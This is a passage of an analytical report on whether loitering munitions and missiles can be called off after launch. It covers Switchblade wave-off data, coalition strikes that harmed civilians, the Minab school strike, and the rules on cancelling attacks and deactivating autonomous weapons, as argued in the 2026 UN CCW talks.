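He answered the fear of enemy use by arguing that governments already protect launch codes and could protect destruct codes by similar means. Under his proposal, the destruct system would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis, but leaders could disable it permanently once they had made an irreversible decision to attack. Stolen codes would then be useless to an enemy.

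This is a good answer to the technical worry, though it adds another command that has to arrive. It doesn't fully answer the political one. Frankel quotes McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, as saying, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." No engineer can promise that, and Frankel concedes that nobody can reduce the risk of espionage to zero.

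The retired submarine commanders he spoke to disliked the idea because it would make the weapons more complicated and less reliable. They objected more strongly to locks that prevent a launch without a code, because a destruct system at least left the commander free to fire.

A destruct command could also make leaders more willing to launch. After a warning of attack, a president who could still destroy the missiles during their flight of about 20 minutes might launch them before checking whether the warning was real. Frankel mentions the danger that leaders would "play chicken" in this way but thinks history makes it unlikely. The American manual on close air support treats the same temptation as real even for a single bomb, warning planners not to promote post-launch abort as a way of protecting civilians.

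A destruct device that can be switched off in wartime makes more sense for conventional missiles than it did for nuclear ones. The accidents at Kaohsiung and in India both happened in peacetime, when an owner who destroys a missile by mistake loses little more than money. If the device stayed on only until a war began, an enemy would have very little to exploit. Taiwan already had the hardware, but fitted it only to missiles meant for planned launches, not to those its crews were only supposed to practise with.

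## How often wave-off is used

No army appears to publish a count of the strikes its operators call off after launch. The best public figure comes from William Nichols, who ran the US Army's Switchblade programme. He told C4ISRNET in August 2015 that "on more than a dozen occasions" in Afghanistan the wave-off had prevented civilian casualties that mortars and similar weapons could have caused.

### Nichols's dozen

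Nichols counted only one kind of wave-off. Operators also wave off when they lose sight of the target or line up badly, so the total may be far more than a dozen. He did not count cases where an operator should have waved off but didn't.

To turn the dozen into a rate, we would need to know how many missiles American troops had fired, and Nichols declined to tell C4ISRNET even how many the Army had sent. Earlier, in October 2011, he had said that troops had fired "under a dozen" since the weapon first went to Afghanistan the year before, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *U.S. Flew Kamikaze Drones Against Taliban* (Mortimer, 2011).

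In February 2013 the director of the Army's Rapid Equipping Force said that commanders in the field wanted "dramatically more" Switchblades than they had received in late 2012, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *$15.8M U.S. Army Orders for AeroVironment Switchblade Tactical Missile Systems* (2013). AeroVironment's history of the weapon, *Switchblade*, says that Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel designated it for urgent fielding that year and that the company sped up production. By 2020 the company had built 5,000. That total includes five years of production after Nichols spoke, as well as missiles that never left storage.

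| Missiles fired by August 2015 (assumed) | Share represented by a dozen wave-offs |
|---|---|
| 75 | 16% |
| 500 | 2.4% |
| 4,000 | 0.3% |

Seventy-five is probably too low, given the demand in 2013. The 4,000 figure comes from secondary accounts of missiles deployed or produced, and troops had surely fired far fewer. The wide range mostly reflects how little people outside the Army know about how many were fired.

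Nichols's comparison is also generous to the wave-off, because he set the Switchblade against mortars, which have no abort function. A fairer test would compare the Switchblade with the same missile without a wave-off. The Switchblade's warhead is small and directional, so some of the dozen dives might have hurt no bystander even if the operator had continued. An operator who knew that the dive was final might also have watched for longer before starting it.

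### Counts from Israel, the coalition and Britain

Israel gave an unusually specific count of diverted missiles after its May 2021 campaign in Gaza. Major General Aharon Haliwa, head of the military's operations directorate, said that the air force had already fired five very expensive missiles when new intelligence cast doubt on whether any combatants were at the target. The military diverted all five into the sea, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel did everything possible to avoid civilian casualties in Gaza* (2021). All five seem to have been aimed at one site, so they are better counted as one decision than as five. Haliwa was speaking at a ceremony for a new military spokesman and gave no figure for the rest of the campaign.

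In February 2024 Israel's military said that it cancels strikes "in many cases" when it finds civilians unexpectedly present, and published three examples from its war against Hamas (IDF, 2024). In one, somebody spotted an ambulance after the order to strike, and the aircraft's operator diverted the munition. In the other two, the military describes holding back or cancelling a strike, apparently before release, so only the ambulance example seems to be an abort of a weapon already on its way.

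The fullest record of strikes in which people came into danger after release and the weapon still hit comes from the US-led coalition that fought Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. In January 2018 the journalist Azmat Khan asked the US military for its files on 167 strikes that the coalition had judged to have harmed civilians. Khan's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2018) quotes the coalition's short public account of each strike.

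In 42 of the 167 strikes, the coalition said that the danger to civilians arose after the aircraft had released its weapon. Usually a civilian walked, drove or rode a motorcycle into the target area. In one strike, five lorry drivers who had fled after warning shots went back to their vehicles. In another, the target vehicle slowed in a populated area and the munition killed 15 people. Roughly 85 civilians died in these 42 strikes. In about 15 more, the crew had not seen the civilians, or reviewers found the harm when they watched the video afterwards.

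These 42 strikes make up a quarter of Khan's list and a third of its first 122 entries, which contain nearly all the detail about how people were harmed. In each, the crew would have had reason to divert the weapon, but the coalition's accounts don't show how many crews could have done so. The coalition did not give the type of weapon, how many seconds were left or whether anyone aboard saw the motorcycle coming. Its explanation was also convenient, because hitting a civilian who appears after release is easier to excuse than hitting one the crew overlooked.

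These cases occurred among a much larger number of attacks. CJTF-OIR (2017), the coalition's headquarters, counted 42,089 engagements up to February 2017 and accepted 102 reports of civilian casualties, equal to 0.24 percent of engagements. That rate is probably too low, because the coalition's reviewers spoke to pilots and watched video but usually couldn't interview witnesses or visit the site.

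The best-known success in the same campaign is the single diversion near Shaddadi in 2015. The coalition regularly published lists of the harm it had done but had no matching list of the harm it had avoided, so these counts don't show that crews failed 42 times for every success.

Britain confirmed its first civilian death of the campaign only after more than 1,600 strikes, according to The Independent. On 26 March 2018 an RAF Reaper fired a Hellfire at three fighters in a vehicle in eastern Syria, and a man on a motorbike crossed into the strike area at the last moment. As reported, the defence secretary did not tell Parliament whether the crew had tried to divert the missile.

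There seems to be no count of wave-offs in Ukraine, although operators there probably fly more attack drones than operators anywhere else in the world. Jajcay's tally of his own team's sorties separates hits, jamming and duds, but has no figure for strikes the pilot called off. Strike videos online wouldn't fill the gap, because units post them to show what they have hit and have little reason to post strikes they called off.

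### Why the numbers stay hidden

A successful wave-off leaves little trace. Nobody is hurt, so nobody complains, and the person spared may never know that a munition was overhead. If the operator then attacks something else, the unit reports a hit. If the operator detonates the missile in the air, the ammunition records show one missile used, as they would for a strike.

Someone in the Army must have been collecting reports of wave-offs for Nichols to offer a rough number, so the Army may have much better data than it has released. Bode and Watts faced the same shortage of public data when they tried to judge the quality of operators' control.

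Failures to abort are hard to identify for other reasons. Survivors can tell investigators that a missile hit them, but not whether the operator saw them and hesitated or had them in view and didn't notice them. Only the video and the crew's account can show that, and the military that fired the weapon has both.

The British death came to light because the Ministry of Defence reviewed its own strike. The ministry had first announced the attack as a success, and Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm from air strikes, found no public report of the motorcyclist's death. Journalists brought the deaths in the 2021 Kabul strike to light. Connecting Vets' *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover*, an investigation of American drone strikes in Afghanistan in 2019, draws on leaked footage and more than two dozen interviews with drone pilots, military lawyers and others, a level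 of attention that few strikes get.

Crews may not know that they had reason to abort a strike. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, described a strike near Mosul on 13 January 2017 that killed eight civilians beside a house. Nobody noticed the civilians before the strike, but analysts later found them on the video. A survey of crews about their failures to abort would have missed this strike.

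### Five things that have to go right

A wave-off saves somebody only if the link works, the warning sign shows up in the picture, the operator notices it in time and chooses to stop, and the munition pulls out of its dive. The table lists an invented probability for each condition, assuming that the conditions in the rows above it hold.

| Condition | What can defeat it | Invented chance |
|---|---|---|
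| The link works in both directions | Jamming, hills, distance | 90% |
| The camera shows the warning sign | Darkness, a roof, too few pixels | 60% |
| The operator notices before the cutoff | Attention on the aim point, too few seconds | 60% |
| The operator decides to stop | Doubt, orders, a nearly flat battery | 70% |
| The munition pulls out | Too little height, a fault | 95% |

The chance of stopping the strike is the product:

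0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.22

No single value is dreadful, yet nearly four in five of the strikes that ought to stop would go ahead.

If the munition never failed to pull out, the result would rise only from 22 to 23 percent. If operators noticed nine warning signs in ten instead of six, it would rise to 32 percent. A better camera, a second person watching the edges of the picture, or an abort cutoff one second later could each help more than a more reliable airframe.

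Manufacturers and armies have demonstrated the last condition most often. Anderson's operators waved off repeatedly in the Utah desert, but they knew beforehand that they would, so they did not have to notice anything or change their minds.

The values also differ from war to war. Nichols's figure of a dozen came from Afghanistan, where operators faced much less jamming than they do in Ukraine. Even if it were a proper rate, it would be a poor guide to how often operators wave off munitions in the Donbas.

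The conditions also don't vary independently, so several of the values fall at once when conditions are bad. A hill that blocks the radio signal may also force the operator to rely on an old picture, and a commander who sets a rushed tempo makes it harder both to notice a child and to call off the attack.

### Why operators carry on

People often continue with a plan after the facts that justified it have changed, which accident researchers call plan continuation bias. By the time the aircraft is diving, the operator has already identified the target, often with other people's agreement, and aimed at it. To act on new information, the operator has to reverse a decision that felt settled a minute earlier.

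Civil aviation has similar data on go-arounds, in which a pilot climbs away and tries the landing again, as a Navy pilot does after a wave-off. Airlines set limits for a safe approach, such as the aircraft's speed and rate of descent. An approach outside those limits counts as unstable, and the pilot is supposed to go around.

Pilots rarely go around from an unstable approach. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), the foundation's vice president Greg Marshall says that about 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that only around 3 percent of those end in a go-around. At those rates, 400 of every 10,000 approaches would be unstable, and pilots would continue 388 of them.

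This isn't because pilots reject the rule. Most know it and don't dispute it, according to an earlier Flight Safety Foundation article, which cites studies by Airbus and the US aviation regulator with a slightly lower range of 2 to 3 percent. Contributors to a pilots' forum thread, *Question, about prior research*, blame plan continuation bias and the way tasks pile up late in an approach, when the pilot has the least attention to spare for reconsidering. A forum is a weak source, but the same pile-up of tasks would affect someone steering a munition.

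The 3 percent figure does not carry over to weapons. Most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, so a pilot who breaks the rule and continues is usually right to expect one. Going around also has risks. According to a working paper for ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, pilots are more likely to lose control of the aircraft in a go-around than in other phases of flight. The paper also reports that just over half of the runway excursions (when an aircraft leaves the runway) in a 16-year period followed stable approaches.

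Other differences could make wave-offs either more or less common than go-arounds. A Switchblade operator can wave off at almost no personal risk and lose little more than some battery charge, which should make wave-offs more common. But the operator is kilometres away from the people in danger, whereas a pilot will be aboard if the landing goes wrong. The operator also has only a few seconds to judge whether a grey shape is a child, without the written limits that a pilot can check against instruments.

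Experience probably misleads operators about risk in the same way it misleads pilots. A pilot who lands safely from an unstable approach has some reason to think the next one will be fine. An operator who continues an attack despite a doubt, and later hears of no civilian deaths, has the same reason, but the evidence is weaker because nobody may have checked whether civilians died.

The bias can also begin long before the dive. In the Kabul strike, a team in Qatar built one assumption on another over eight hours and had become sure about the car by the time the children appeared. The official account cited "confirmation bias", the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Afghanistan civilian casualties*.

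Airlines can learn how rarely their pilots go around because aircraft record their speed and height, and an analyst can compare the recordings with the limits. But the foundation's project found that managers often did not know how well their own pilots complied. An army could use recorded data in the same way for loitering munitions. The control unit already receives the abort command, so it could store the time of each one with the video. Reviewers could also check a sample of completed dives for warning signs that the operator missed.

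### Minab: an error in the target file

A wave-off works well when something changes late, such as a motorcycle arriving, but much less well when somebody put the wrong building on a target list weeks earlier.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 100 schoolchildren, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). A preliminary American military inquiry found that a US Tomahawk had hit the school because of a targeting mistake. American forces were attacking an Iranian base next door, according to the New York Times report carried in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The school building had once belonged to that base, and officers at Central Command had worked out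 the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The information was years out of date. A CNN report carried by KEYT describes satellite images from 2013 in which the school and the base shared one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the school's courtyard.

Three sources later told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources were anonymous and were describing an inquiry that the Pentagon had still not published five months after the strike, but the satellite images alone are enough to show that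 the file was wrong.

Recent Tomahawks can take a new target in flight, so a controller may well have had the time and the means to redirect this one, but nobody had a reason to. A photograph from the missile would have shown the expected building at the expected coordinates. It could have prevented the strike only if it had happened to show the children and somebody had taken them as evidence that the whole target was wrong.

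A fresh look before launch would have had a far better chance of catching the mistake, because an analyst with the December image and an hour could have asked why a military building had a separate gate and a crowd in its yard. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) also places the failure before launch, arguing that the use of outdated intelligence shows American forces did not take all feasible precautions.

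| Kind of error | Example | Can a last look catch it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone arrives after release | Many of the coalition's 42 strikes | Yes, if there is time | Watching the approaches to the target |
| Someone was there all along, unnoticed | The house near Mosul | Sometimes | A second observer |
| The crew attacks the wrong place | A pilot confuses two locations | Only if the picture looks wrong | Checking the location aloud with others |
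| The target file is wrong | Minab | Rarely | Fresh intelligence before launch |

The pilot's confusion in the third row is a documented type of error. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), by the American research organisation CNA, draws on thousands of incidents to classify how strikes harmed civilians in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. It describes a pilot who wrongly linked information about a threat to the place where civilians and friendly troops were, and attacked them. A last look before a strike is little use if the person looking is sure that these are the people they were told about.

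Haliwa's five missiles are the main public exception to the last row. The military doubted the target itself and acted on that doubt while the missiles were in flight. The doubt came from new intelligence that reached a headquarters, not from a camera in the missile. An abort can stop a strike based on an error in the target file only if somebody is still checking the file while the weapon is in the air.

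### Whether wave-off leads to riskier strikes

Nichols also told C4ISRNET in 2015 that the Switchblade had let troops use firepower where the presence of civilians would otherwise have ruled it out. This claim does not fit easily with his figure of a dozen.

A wave-off saved people if the unit would have fired mortars without Switchblades. If the unit would instead have held its fire because families were nearby, launching the Switchblade created the danger that the wave-off later removed. Nichols didn't say which was the case on each of the dozen occasions.

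Officials have long presented the wave-off as a reason to be comfortable with strikes near civilians. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Flick of a Switch*, a promotional story about the Switchblade, describes a hypothetical sniper on the roof of a building full of civilians. In this scenario, a helicopter's missile would probably kill some of the civilians, while a soldier with a Switchblade kills only the sniper and can abort if the sniper has gone. The story does not consider what happens if someone else comes onto the roof two seconds before impact. An Army official quoted by Gizmodo called the ability to wave off "unique to this weapon over almost all other weapons".

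The wave-off function also removed an earlier safeguard, because it helped Anderson's group get the Switchblade classed as a direct-fire weapon, which soldiers could use without the usual clearance to fire. Responsibility for stopping a strike passed from an officer who might have refused it before launch to an operator who could stop it in the last seconds, when refusing was hardest.

Whether the Switchblade reduces civilian harm depends on how often troops would otherwise have fired mortars. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mortar fire near civilians harms one of them 30 percent of the time, and a Switchblade does so 6 percent of the time after accounting for wave-off. The Switchblade then reduces harm if troops would otherwise have fired mortars in more than one in five of these situations (6 divided by 30). If they would nearly always have held their fire, it adds harm, however well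 each operator behaves.

Anderson's account in Statecraft suggests that holding fire was common. He recalls a 2009 directive from the commanding general on reducing collateral damage, and says that "all collateral damage was really frowned upon". Holding fire can also lead to casualties, because a mortar team that gets away can shell the outpost again the next day, and it may hit a village instead.

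Evidence from larger drones partly supports the worry. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* cites a study of military incident reports from Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011, which found drone strikes ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by conventional aircraft, even though drone crews can usually watch for longer and can often divert their missiles. Commanders may have trusted drone crews with harder targets, closer to homes, or the crews may have been worse at judging what they saw. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

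The Switchblade also has a small warhead, and Nichols said that an operator could fly the missile through a window with almost no chance of hurting anyone in the next room. If that is right, the small warhead alone could justify some strikes that would not be justified with a mortar, and the wave-off is only partly responsible for the results, good or bad.

The ability to wave off a munition probably makes any given strike safer, but it probably also leads commanders to approve more strikes near civilians. No public figures show which effect is larger. Commanders can avoid the second effect by judging each strike as though nobody could stop the munition. The wave-off would then only add safety, but commanders would have to reject some of the strikes that Nichols was pleased the Switchblade had made possible.

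## The duty to cancel an attack and the rules on deactivation

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to call off some strikes they have already ordered. Under Article 57(2)(b), they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so if it becomes apparent that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.

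This duty doesn't cover every case in which an operator might want to wave off. If the vehicle on the screen turns out to be an ambulance, the operator has to cancel the attack. If it is an enemy truck and a woman walks up to it, the attacker has to weigh the harm to her against the value of the target. Killing her to destroy a truck full of blankets would probably be excessive, but it might not be if the target were a rocket launcher about to fire on a town.

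The United States, Israel and Turkey make loitering munitions and have not joined the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers a slightly softer form of the duty to be part of customary law, which binds every state. In this form, each side must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack. Britain joined the protocol, and declared in 1998 that the duty applies only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel the attack.

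### Does the law require weapons that can be stopped?

The main argument that Article 57 doesn't require an abort function in every weapon is based on artillery. A crew can't stop a shell it has fired, and no government treats shells as illegal for that reason. On the British reading, the crew's duty to cancel ends when the shell leaves the barrel. A requirement for every weapon would outlaw shells, unguided rockets and most bombs, which the states that negotiated the article plainly didn't intend.

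The opposing argument starts from paragraph 2(a) of the same article, which requires planners to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. Suppose a platoon has a mortar and a Switchblade, either of which could destroy an enemy mortar team, and a family lives in the next courtyard. The platoon has to consider that it could call off the Switchblade if the children came outside, as well as the warhead's size and the operator's view of the courtyard.

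But the platoon can choose only among the weapons it has. Article 36 of the protocol comes closer to regulating what governments buy, because it requires a state acquiring a new weapon to check whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon without an abort function is unlikely to be prohibited in all circumstances, since it could be used in empty desert or on the open sea.

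The duty to cancel an attack gives armies an odd incentive to leave out abort functions, because only an army that installs one takes on a duty to use it. The law partly offsets this by requiring a crew that can't stop its weapon after launch to be surer before launching it.

Checks made before launch work well enough for a shell, which lands within a minute or so of the crew's decision, but badly for a munition that searches by itself for hours. A crew could check everything correctly at noon, and a clinic could open beside the target radar by three o'clock. The example of the shell therefore justifies short flights without an abort function much better than long ones.

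The duty applies only once a problem becomes apparent, and a crew cannot see a reason to stop through a munition that sends no video. Article 57(2)(a) requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target beforehand, but it is less settled whether anyone must keep checking afterwards. At UN talks in September 2026, Norway argued that the duty of "constant care" in Article 57 requires attackers to reassess as circumstances change, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate.

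### The Pentagon's 2023 directive

The United States has a more specific rule in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the Pentagon issued on 25 January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Sari (2026), a paper on target selection from the University of Exeter, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so software can't give that input.

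This would stop a Harpy-like munition from searching past its time limit or leaving its area, but the munition could still hit a radar with a school bus parked beside it if the radar was inside the area and the strike came before the time limit. Only a person watching, or much better software, could prevent that.

The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under a separate rule, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses communications must not select and attack new targets by itself. For example, a munition already locked on to a truck its operator chose may finish that attack, but it may not choose another target.

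The rule therefore forbids software from picking a target after the operator has lost contact, which is the most dangerous behaviour on link loss, but only in semi-autonomous weapons. A developer who wants a weapon to do that has to classify it as autonomous, which normally requires approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

The directive does not require every weapon to have an abort function. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes fire-and-forget missiles, most of which nobody can stop after launch. It does favour the function in one case, by letting some autonomous systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks skip the senior review if an operator supervises them and can step in to end an engagement.

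### "And/or" in the UN draft

States have been discussing international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A group of governmental experts (GGE) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group's working draft of 18 December, *Rolling text* (2025), describes LAWS as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

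The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take to ensure it. One is to make sure that LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner" and/or have a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

Because of the "and/or", a state can choose either half. The table applies the wording to five possible designs for an autonomous munition.

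| Design | Meets the December wording? | Can a person stop the dive? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link with an abort command | Yes, if the command also deactivates the weapon in time | Yes, until the cutoff or link loss |
| No link, self-destruct timer | Yes | No |
| No link, fuze that dies with the battery | Yes | No |
| Radio link and self-destruct timer | Yes | Yes, until the cutoff or link loss |
| No link, mechanical fuze that stays live | No | No |

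A maker could comply with the rules on deactivation by adding a timer to a munition that takes no orders after launch. The timer wouldn't help anyone near the target, because it destroys the munition only if no target has turned up. A munition set to self-destruct 30 minutes after launch could find a truck after 12 minutes, dive and explode.

Such mechanisms, like the rules on mines and cluster munitions, guard against weapons that never find a target, whereas the duty to cancel applies when a weapon has found one and is about to hit the wrong thing.

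One argument for keeping the "or" is that jamming can block a deactivation command, while a timer would still work. Requiring both would effectively prohibit munitions designed to fight without a communications link.

The draft avoids this central disagreement. A state that wants to forbid such munitions near towns would need to replace the "or" with "and", because the "or" allows them. The draft also recommends time and area limits in a separate measure, which would reduce the danger from a munition without a link, but it sets no numbers.

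### Control throughout the operation

The wording had changed by the first week of September 2026, when the experts met for the last time. In the United Nations transcript for 1 September, the delegates of the United Arab Emirates and Ecuador describe the measure as an ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in a timely manner. Neither says who or what would deactivate it.

The ICRC's delegate gave the most demanding reading of this version. She said the word "can" meant a user must be able to do what the measure lists, even if they don't always do it. On that reading, a timer alone would not be enough, because somebody has to be able to switch the weapon off.

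China proposed looser wording, under which developers would incorporate "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" as needed. Its delegate pointed out that some small systems deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. China's wording would let each state decide when an abort was needed.

The United States objected to "timely", arguing that the law of war sets no abstract time limits on a weapon's operation. It proposed measures, where feasible, to neutralise or deactivate a weapon that "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated", an idea taken from the 1996 landmine protocol. Under that wording, an autonomous munition diving at a bus it had misidentified as a troop carrier might still be serving its purpose, since there would still be enemy vehicles to attack.

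The American delegate also proposed a separate measure "to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" where feasible. This was much closer to Article 57 than the clause on deactivation, because it concerned stopping one attack while keeping the weapon in service, which a wave-off does but a self-destruct timer does not. The measure was weak because it applied only where feasible. The delegate said that intervening during an operation is sometimes not feasible, and a weapon built without a link makes it infeasible.

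The longest argument that day was about how much control people must keep after launch. Ireland had proposed that they remain able to put their judgment into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in practice. Its example was air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene meaningfully.

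The example is fair, but it covers only the shortest engagements. A munition that circles for an hour before attacking gives a person plenty of time to intervene, so a rule could sensibly treat long and short engagements differently.

Finland also thought the Irish wording went too far. Its delegate said that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. She added that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence could abort at any point.

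The first claim is right, and an abort cutoff is exactly that. The second is too strong, because a diving munition needs time to pull out before it hits the ground, whether a person or software gives the order. In the earlier example, a Switchblade at top speed had to begin pulling out at least 0.9 seconds before impact. Software could save some of the time taken by the link and the operator's reaction, but it would also have to recognise the reason to stop. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser quoted in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), doubts that autonomous weapons can tell a soldier who is fighting from one who is wounded or surrendering.

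Norway tried to save the Irish idea by narrowing it. Its delegate said that if the law requires a judgment at a given moment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. This would usually require nothing more for an interceptor in its last two seconds, but it could require a working link to a munition circling over a town. The difference comes from what the law requires, not from a general preference for human control.

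Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. The American approach, as he understood it, might require only that personnel act with care. A diligent commander could meet that standard and still launch a munition that nobody could stop.

Israel took the opposite view. Its delegate said that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its settings, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising the operation continuously. Israel also wanted the list of measures, including deactivation, to apply only "where appropriate". This would allow a weapon like the original Harpy, whose crew makes every decision before launch.

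The ICRC, like Switzerland, Ireland and France, accepts that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself. Its delegate said that people must instead control the weapon's effects in each particular attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. Aborting an attack and choosing targets that can't easily become civilian are two ways to do this. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These remain military targets, whereas a bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be taking children home by the afternoon.

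This is better than requiring an abort function in every weapon, because it still works when the link fails. But it doesn't protect people near the target. If a tank drives into a market, protecting them depends on limits on how long and where the weapon can operate, or on an operator who can still wave it off.

### The text adopted in September

On Thursday 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, moved the paragraphs on control into informal talks. The next evening he stopped the clock so the group could continue past its deadline, and it adopted its report by consensus that night.

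The list of measures moved from paragraph 36 in the July draft to paragraph 38 in the chair's proposal of 1 September, and to paragraph 37 two days later. Turkey's statement a few hours before adoption refers to one of the measures as 36(d).

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that negotiators removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, partly at the insistence of Russia and the United States. It does not list the deactivation measure among the cuts. Removing "design and development" still matters for aborts, because a commander can't add a data link to a weapon on the day of the attack.

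The chair's new version also changed the central requirement from "human judgment and control", the wording in earlier drafts, to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase suggested continuing human control of the weapon. Pakistan warned that "control" alone could come to mean a machine's control of itself. A self-destruct timer would be an example.

According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey told the meeting that these references should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the "must" clauses apply to each state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations, and that its own acceptance did not make them customary law. Turkey has no treaty duty under Article 57, so on this reading the report adds none.

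The text is not binding on anyone else either. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the 128 states in the convention agreed to it as a document that could lead to international rules, and that the United States had wanted flexibility on human judgment.

### Weapons whose targets a person selects

Most of the weapons in the earlier sections probably fall outside the UN text. Under paragraph 25(a), a system is not a LAWS if people have determined the specific target or specific group of targets it attacks. A class of targets, such as "any tank", doesn't count as a specific group, because the system then selects which tank to attack.

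The chair stated for the record, hours before adoption, that he understood a "specific group" to mean one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. He added that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do.

| Weapon | Who picks the target | Is it a LAWS under the text? | Can anyone stop it in flight? |
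|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | Crew | No | No |
| Fire-and-forget missile, locked on before launch | Gunner | Probably not | Usually not |
| Switchblade 300 | Operator | Probably not | Yes, until about four seconds before impact |
| Munition that loses its link after lock-on | Operator | Probably not | No |
| Original Harpy | The munition | Yes | No |
| The drone in the Swedish ALMA test | The software | Yes | Yes, while the link holds |

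The two right-hand columns differ because the negotiators set out to regulate machines that choose targets, and a rule about calling off attacks would have a different scope. The text therefore covers the Swedish drone, which had a pilot standing by, but probably doesn't cover a locked-on munition that nobody can reach.

States could argue either way about whether the text covers the Mini Harpy. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that it does, because the weapon can find radars by itself. But when its operator selects a particular vehicle on the video, the exclusion may apply to that attack.

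Earlier that week, Ireland had called the exclusion a loophole, according to a United Nations transcript. Its delegate argued that the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates after the operator has chosen the target. An operator might approve a strike on a column of six trucks, which could be parked outside a hospital when the munition arrives an hour later. Brazil wanted to tie the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Another delegation answered that the essential question is who determines the target, not when, according to a separate United Nations transcript.

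Ireland had the better argument on aborts. Article 57(2)(b) exists because circumstances can change after a human makes the choice, just as they can after a machine does. It still applies to attacks with the excluded weapons, at least for the states it binds. The exclusion would only exempt those weapons from the more detailed measures on time, area and deactivation.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

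The experts recommended that the convention's Review Conference, which meets every five years, endorse their text and decide what should follow. Austria's delegate complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. She said another mandate merely to talk would settle nothing, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

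Most governments wanted to negotiate binding rules. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour, including 70 voting members of the convention, or about 55 percent of its membership. In October a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations passed by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

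The convention's members decide by consensus, not by majority vote. WGCU reported that the United States arrived in Geneva proposing five years of work on non-binding guidelines. After five days of talks, the conference agreed early on Saturday 21 November to a two-year mandate. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the experts will "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate".

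The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Anews reports that the experts can recommend a binding protocol, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the possibility was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument at once.

States that lose patience with the convention's process could also negotiate a separate treaty, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s with the Ottawa Convention. They could then require both an abort command and a self-destruct mechanism without needing every state to agree. But a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would not cover the makers of the Switchblade, the Geran-2 and the Harop.
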